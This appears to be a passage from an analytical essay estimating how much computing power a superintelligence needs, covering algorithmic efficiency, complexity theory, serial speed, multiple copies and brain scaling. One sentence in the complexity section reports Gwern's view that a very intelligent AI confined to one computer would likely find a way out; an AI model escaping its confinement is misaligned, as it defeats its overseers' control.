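Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that further software improvements could be equivalent to about 12 orders of magnitude more computation. If all of that gain applied to running an AI, a 60-petaflop machine could do what would take 6e28 FLOP/s with today's software, and almost nobody would doubt that it was enough to run a superintelligence.

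The estimate has two parts:

1. **Catching up with people: about 5 orders of magnitude.** A human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP. In March 2025 Forethought projected that GPT-6 would take 1e29 to train, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6's computation was as useful as a person's, GPT-6 would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning.
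2. **Going beyond people: another 4 to 10.** People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they take in teaches them little, and brains have to work within biological limits. Forethought takes the size of this gain from another of its papers, by Davidson and Houlden.

The total is 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint.

Every step of this estimate involves a guess, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation would move the lifetime figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The projection for GPT-6 is 200 times Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, and the gap between Grok 4 and a human lifetime is less than three orders of magnitude. The assumption that a machine's computation is as useful as a person's is hard even to interpret for a system that can prove new theorems but is unreliable with charts. The second part of the estimate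 is the least certain because its range spans a factor of a million.

More importantly for a 60-petaflop machine, the estimate concerns the efficiency of training. A method that learned the same things from a hundred-thousandth of the data would cut training compute by a factor of 100,000 but leave the compute needed to run the system unchanged. Running the finished program takes less compute only if it has fewer weights or needs fewer tokens for a task. If the savings were split evenly between data and weights, a reduction of 12 orders of magnitude in training compute would mean a reduction of six in running compute.

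The first five of the 12 should also not count toward any estimate of k, the factor by which the best algorithm improves on the brain's method, since they only bring software up to the brain's level. Dividing the remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude evenly between data and weights would give a k of between 100 and 100,000. But better lessons and longer hours of study would teach a mind more without reducing the compute needed to run it, so much of this gain could apply to data alone. Forethought's figures are compatible both with a k close to 1, as Cannell expects, and with one so large that 60 petaflops would be far more than a superintelligence needs.

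### The objection from computational complexity

Some critics think mathematics limits how good any algorithm can be. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many problems the known exact methods soon take too long as the size increases. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6e16 possible trips, so a 60-petaflop machine that spent one operation on each could try them all in a second. With 25 cities it would need two months, and with 30 cities it would need more than two million years.

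The technologist Ramez Naam argued from examples like this that greater intelligence will bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued more loosely that some mathematical problems are so hard that people who can work on them need not fear for their jobs, at least for now. This matters for the 60-petaflop claim because a mind only slightly better than a human one might need vastly more computation, in which case spare capacity would add almost no intelligence.

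In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern lists the premises this argument needs and rejects all of them. The argument requires that most tasks that matter belong to the hard classes, that someone who can solve only small cases would gain little from solving slightly larger ones, and that small gains stay small as they accumulate.

He objects to the first because the theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and real problems seldom need an exact answer or present the worst case. People have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, using methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes without trying them. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company. A company can also change the problem, as warehouse owners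 do when they paint lines on the floor so that a robot doesn't have to see as well as a person.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design, so two programs whose work grows at the same rate can still differ a thousandfold in speed. The theory therefore can't show how close a brain is to the best possible program. People face the same mathematical barriers as computers, and a superintelligence only needs to get further than people have.

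Even a small lead can be decisive in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. By the standard formula, the program would score about 94% in single games but win about 99.8% of five-game matches. He also points out, in response to Naam's calculation, that an AI doesn't have to design an inferior successor because it can copy itself. Myhrvold's version is less convincing now, since chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense as the mathematics he thought safe from AI, and AI now also solves open problems in mathematics.

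Gwern criticises Naam for assuming a fixed amount of hardware, since a powerful AI can always acquire more, but the 60-petaflop claim makes the same assumption. Gwern allows that Naam's argument might apply to an AI confined for ever to a single computer, though he doubts that such an AI could be very intelligent if it never found a way out. Some problems, such as simulating a large molecule exactly, will stay out of reach of any program on one machine. But the claim doesn't require an AI that can do everything, and complexity theory gives no reason to think that the limit for a 60-petaflop machine lies near human ability.

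### Why past progress can't show where the floor is

The record of progress can't establish the minimum computation needed for intelligence any more than complexity theory can, because the size of past gains doesn't show how much improvement remains. For example, sorting a million names by comparing each one with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort needs at most 19 million, an improvement of about 26,000-fold. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs can guarantee a sorted list in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons, so merge sort is already within 3% of the minimum.

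The minimum number of steps also depends on how the task is defined. If the list contains whole numbers of limited length, a program can sort them digit by digit without comparing any two, and finish a million of them in a few million steps. Nobody has proved a minimum for intelligence, because a proof would need an exact definition of intelligence and there isn't one.

The record so far would look much the same whether the minimum computation needed for present abilities is ten times or ten billion times lower than what today's best programs use, so it is a poor guide to how long improvement can continue. If computation needs kept falling threefold a year, running a given system would take a hundredth of the computation after a little over four years, and the 50-million-fold improvement that Yudkowsky's 286 requires would take about 16 years. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret. The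 cost of an old benchmark score may fall more slowly because programs are nearing the least computation it requires, because the early price premium has gone, or because developers have moved on to harder tests.

The falling need for computing power also concerns abilities that some AI already has. Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a large one, which somebody had to build first. Such a trend can begin only when a first system reaches a given level of ability, however inefficiently. No system has yet reached general superintelligence, so there is no initial computing requirement from which to measure a decline.

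## What spare computing power would buy beyond human level

Until someone builds a superintelligence, people can only estimate how much computation it needs by starting from a human-level mind. If such a mind needs 1e15 FLOP/s, a 60-petaflop machine has 60 times the required computing power. Its owner could run the mind 60 times faster, run 60 copies, or build a larger mind.

These options roughly match three kinds of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

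- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that they can divide.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, as people do work that other animals can't.

### One mind running faster

A mind running 60 times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in six days. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that physics allows far more than that. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose a computer has to switch transistors 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one spike. It could still get through

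1e9 / 1,000 = 1e6 spikes per second, one after another,

which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 successive switches a very generous allowance. It covers only the effect of a spike and leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. They would be surprised if that decision needed a chain of well over 1,000 switches, because brains tend to do things in parallel. They offer the figure as an illustration of what is possible, and don't claim that a full simulation of a neuron would run that fast.

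The argument assumes that each neuron has hundreds of its own transistors. Thirty H100s have about 2.4 trillion transistors, or 24 for each of the brain's neurons and one for every 40 synapses. A machine that small has to use the same circuits for many neurons in turn, so its total computing power also limits its speed. If a mind needs 1e15 FLOP/s to run at human speed, one 60-petaflop machine could run it at most 60 times faster. Running it 10,000 times faster would take 1e19 FLOP/s, or about 170 such machines.

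The speedup might not reach 60 times, because 60 petaflops measures throughput, the total number of operations a machine finishes in a second. It doesn't measure serial speed, which is how fast the machine finishes a chain of steps when each depends on the one before. Similarly, a bakery with 60 ovens can bake 60 loaves at once, but each loaf still takes an hour.

Cannell argues that today's chips would provide throughput but very little serial speed. They switch much faster than neurons, but in his view they use up that advantage simulating a large network, so a brain-sized mind would think no faster than a person. Because of the memory limits described earlier, he expects 1,000 graphics chips to run 1,000 instances of one mind at human speed, and a million chips to run a million instances at the same speed.

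Memory alone doesn't justify that last step. If engineers spread one mind over a million chips instead of 1,000, each chip would hold a thousandth as many weights and could read them all 1,000 times as often. To run the mind that much faster, the chips would also have to exchange signals 1,000 times as often, so communication delays would probably limit its speed. Cannell's conclusion therefore depends on how fast chips can communicate. He expects brain-sized minds to run much faster than people only on chips that combine memory and processing, as synapses do.

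Language models provide a partial test, because they need serial speed to write one token after another. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. That is about 560 words a second, or 140 times the reading pace of four words a second assumed earlier. The service fits Cannell's expectations about hardware, because it uses Cerebras processors, which are the size of a dinner plate and have memory beside the arithmetic units. But Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, runs up to eight times faster than its standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell graphics chips, so graphics chips can evidently give up some throughput for serial speed.

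A chip that serves many users at once can share each weight it fetches among them, which lowers the cost but slows each text down. Prices reflect this trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a faster mode at twice the standard rate and batch jobs, which can wait, at half.

A model that writes 140 times faster than a person reads isn't necessarily thinking 140 times faster. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. Larger models also respond more slowly because they have to move more data, according to Cerebras's own account, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). The evidence makes a large speed-up plausible for models of today's size, but nobody has tried it with a network of 1e14 weights.

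Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If a scientist spends half of a project thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking 60 times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast. Mathematics and programming would gain much more, because they involve less waiting.

### Sixty copies working together

Running 60 copies of a mind takes as much computing power as running one at 60 times the speed, but the copies can use all of it only if the work divides into 60 parts. Suppose a project would take one mind 100 days, ten of them spent on steps that must be done in order. Sixty copies could share the other 90 days' work and finish it in 1.5 days, so the whole project would take 11.5 days and be 8.7 times as fast. A million copies would still need ten days. One mind at 60 times the speed would finish in 1.7 days.

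The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N),

where s is the share of the work that can't be divided and N is the number of copies.

| Share that can't be divided | 60 copies | Unlimited copies | One mind, 60 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 times | 100 times | 60 times |
| 10% | 8.7 times | 10 times | 60 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 60 times |

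These figures leave out the time copies spend keeping up with one another. If each copy spends 1% of its day reading the notes of each of the other 59, it spends 59% of its day reading. The 60 copies would then do the work of about 25, even on a project that can be divided perfectly.

Copies also share knowledge and blind spots, so 60 attempts at a problem are no better than one if every copy lacks the same necessary idea. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%. *Are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar point about people: Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed. Human groups at least benefit from their members' different backgrounds. Copies would have to get that variety from different instructions or further training, and a single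 fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a fast mind can generally do anything a comparable group can, at least as well.

The history of science is harder to interpret. A commenter on the reading-group guide counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others produce. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thought the problems had become harder. The first prize-winning experiments on graphene were fairly simple, and each later one was much harder. If poor organisation is the cause, copies that share their memories might avoid much of it. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the decline is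 little evidence of how well minds work together, because one very fast mind would face the same harder problems.

Experiments with AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, measure teamwork more directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. Each team got about the same total amount of work as the single agent, so each member got less. The owner of a 60-petaflop machine faces the same choice between giving a fixed amount of computing power to one agent and dividing it among several.

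Results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent 35%. On a planning test set in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. The teams needlessly assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, and they used up their budget on messages. Teams also did slightly worse at fixing software.

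Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks. A human-level mind would exceed that threshold in most ordinary work, which suggests that splitting it into several agents would often be a mistake. However, their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the threshold is only a tendency.

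Larger teams have had more trouble. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared teams of agents that had to combine information by sending messages with a single agent that had all the information. Teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than the single agent's. On the harder tasks, the rates for teams of 50 were 80% to 100% lower. Task difficulty alone doesn't explain most of the loss, since the single agent did only about 15 percentage points worse on the hardest kind of task than on the easiest. Copies on one machine could avoid some of this loss if each had access to all the information.

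Adding copies can still increase total output. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team of OpenAI's o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised the number of tasks completed from 103 to 187, or 1.8-fold. If every doubling did as well, 60 copies would produce about 34 times as much as one. That is probably optimistic, because the same doubling cut one measure of the team's efficiency from 95% to 47%. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency doesn't grow in step with the number of agents, but suggests that a structured team can keep the overhead down. Most of these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and human-level minds might cooperate much better, though Amdahl's law would still limit their gains.

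### One larger mind

In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked what would happen if Google built a human-level AI on hardware like that of AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at Go, and someone moved it to China's TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of the time. AlphaGo ran at about 0.5 petaflop/s, and TaihuLight could do almost 100, about 200 times as much. Alexander thought an IQ of 20,000 was a stretch, but wondered about 200 or 300, and concluded that it was hard to say.

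He also considered the simpler possibility that the AI would have the same thoughts 200 times faster. An Einstein who made one revolutionary discovery every five years would then make one about every nine days. At 60 times the speed, he would make one a month.

Alexander expects greater intelligence from spare computing power because brains seem to improve with size. Larger brains go with greater intelligence, both across species and among people. He says the step from chimpanzees to people took about five million years and only very minor changes in brain structure. He thinks the time since the australopithecines, early relatives of humans, was too short for evolution to develop complicated new algorithms. It seems mostly to have added neurons, and may have stopped because larger heads wouldn't fit through the birth canal.

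A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a factor of 60 is nearly four triplings. If each tripling brought a gain like the one from chimpanzees to people, the result would be a superintelligence. But that gain may have been exceptional. Cannell agrees that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, but he thinks people pulled so far ahead because they crossed a threshold, after which language let each generation learn from all the earlier ones. An AI trained on human writing already has that advantage and wouldn't gain it again by tripling in size.

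Size is also an unreliable guide across species. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many cortical neurons as people. Cannell suggests they learn less because they mature sooner and live in the open ocean, where there is little to make tools from.

Differences among people are weaker evidence still. The correlation between brain volume and IQ is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so a brain 10% larger than average goes with roughly four extra IQ points. Extending that to a factor of 60 gives more than 150 points, close to Alexander's higher guess, but no real brain is anywhere near that large. Part of the correlation may also come from things that affect both brain volume and IQ, such as childhood nutrition. Einstein's brain was slightly smaller than average, and as Alexander notes, ordinary variation in the same basic design was enough to produce him. That suggests that small improvements in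 how a mind works can matter more than size, and they might need no spare computing power.

A finished program keeps the same weights on a bigger computer, so it can only run faster, run in more copies, or reason for longer. Longer reasoning helps with some problems, but a larger network needs its own training.

Cannell's theory of intelligence puts that training first. He claims that the capability of the best brains and AI systems is roughly proportional to the total computation they have used in learning:

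total training computation = computation per second × seconds of training.

He calculated this for a range of animals and AI systems and found that their ranking broadly matched their abilities. His figures are 2e21 operations for a cat, 2e22 for a raven and 1e25 for a person. GPT-3, at 3e23, falls between the raven and the person.

On this theory, a network 60 times larger with an ordinary human upbringing would have 60 times a person's training computation, a smaller step than the 500-fold gap between ravens and people. Cannell assumes, however, that experience should grow with the size of the network. Sixty times the experience would bring the total to 3,600 times a person's, almost as large a step as from cats to people. If a human lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP, this training would take 3.6e27 FLOP, about seven times as much as Grok 4's. A 60-petaflop machine would need 1,900 years to complete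 the training, but it could run the trained network at human speed if it had enough memory.

Training computation alone doesn't determine capability, which is a serious problem for the theory. Grok 4's training used about 50 times Cannell's figure for a person, but the model wasn't far more intelligent than people in 2025. Cannell describes training computation as a constraint and accepts that AGI may also need new algorithms. That version of the theory is reasonable, but it can't show how much more capable a mind 60 times larger would be.

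### How large the surplus has to be

The surplus a superintelligence needs is m in the formula from the first section. The candidates for m differ by a factor of a billion:

| What counts as superintelligence | m | 60-petaflop machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mind 10 times faster than a person | 10 | 1/6 |
| A mind 10,000 times faster | 10,000 | 170 |
| A group equivalent to 10 million people | 1e7 | 170,000 |
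| A group equivalent to 10 billion people | 1e10 | 170 million |
| A mind of much higher quality | unknown | unknown |

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a group that vastly outperforms every existing mind or organisation across many very general kinds of work. Sixty human-level copies, equivalent to a small company, fall far short of that. Cannell has used the figure of 10 billion human brains for a superintelligence that outweighs humanity as a whole. One critic replied that this was at least 100,000 times too high and that simulating 10 million people would probably be enough, because people in a global economy coordinate so badly. Simulating even 10 million people is far beyond one supercomputer, although the world's AI chips could supply the necessary arithmetic several times over.

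A superintelligence, as defined here, only has to greatly outperform the best individual humans in nearly all intellectual work. Whether running a human-level mind 60 times faster would achieve this depends on what "human-level" means. If the mind matches the best specialist in every field, the speedup would plausibly be enough, at least for work that doesn't involve much waiting. It probably wouldn't be enough for a mind that matches an average person, since few people would discover general relativity even with 60 lifetimes to try.

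The owner could also combine the options, for example by running a mind four times larger at 15 times human speed. *Superintelligence 5* notes that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast AI researcher might find an algorithm that lets a better mind run on the same machine. But it would have to test its ideas there too, and if experiments used half the computing power, it would think only 30 times faster than a person.
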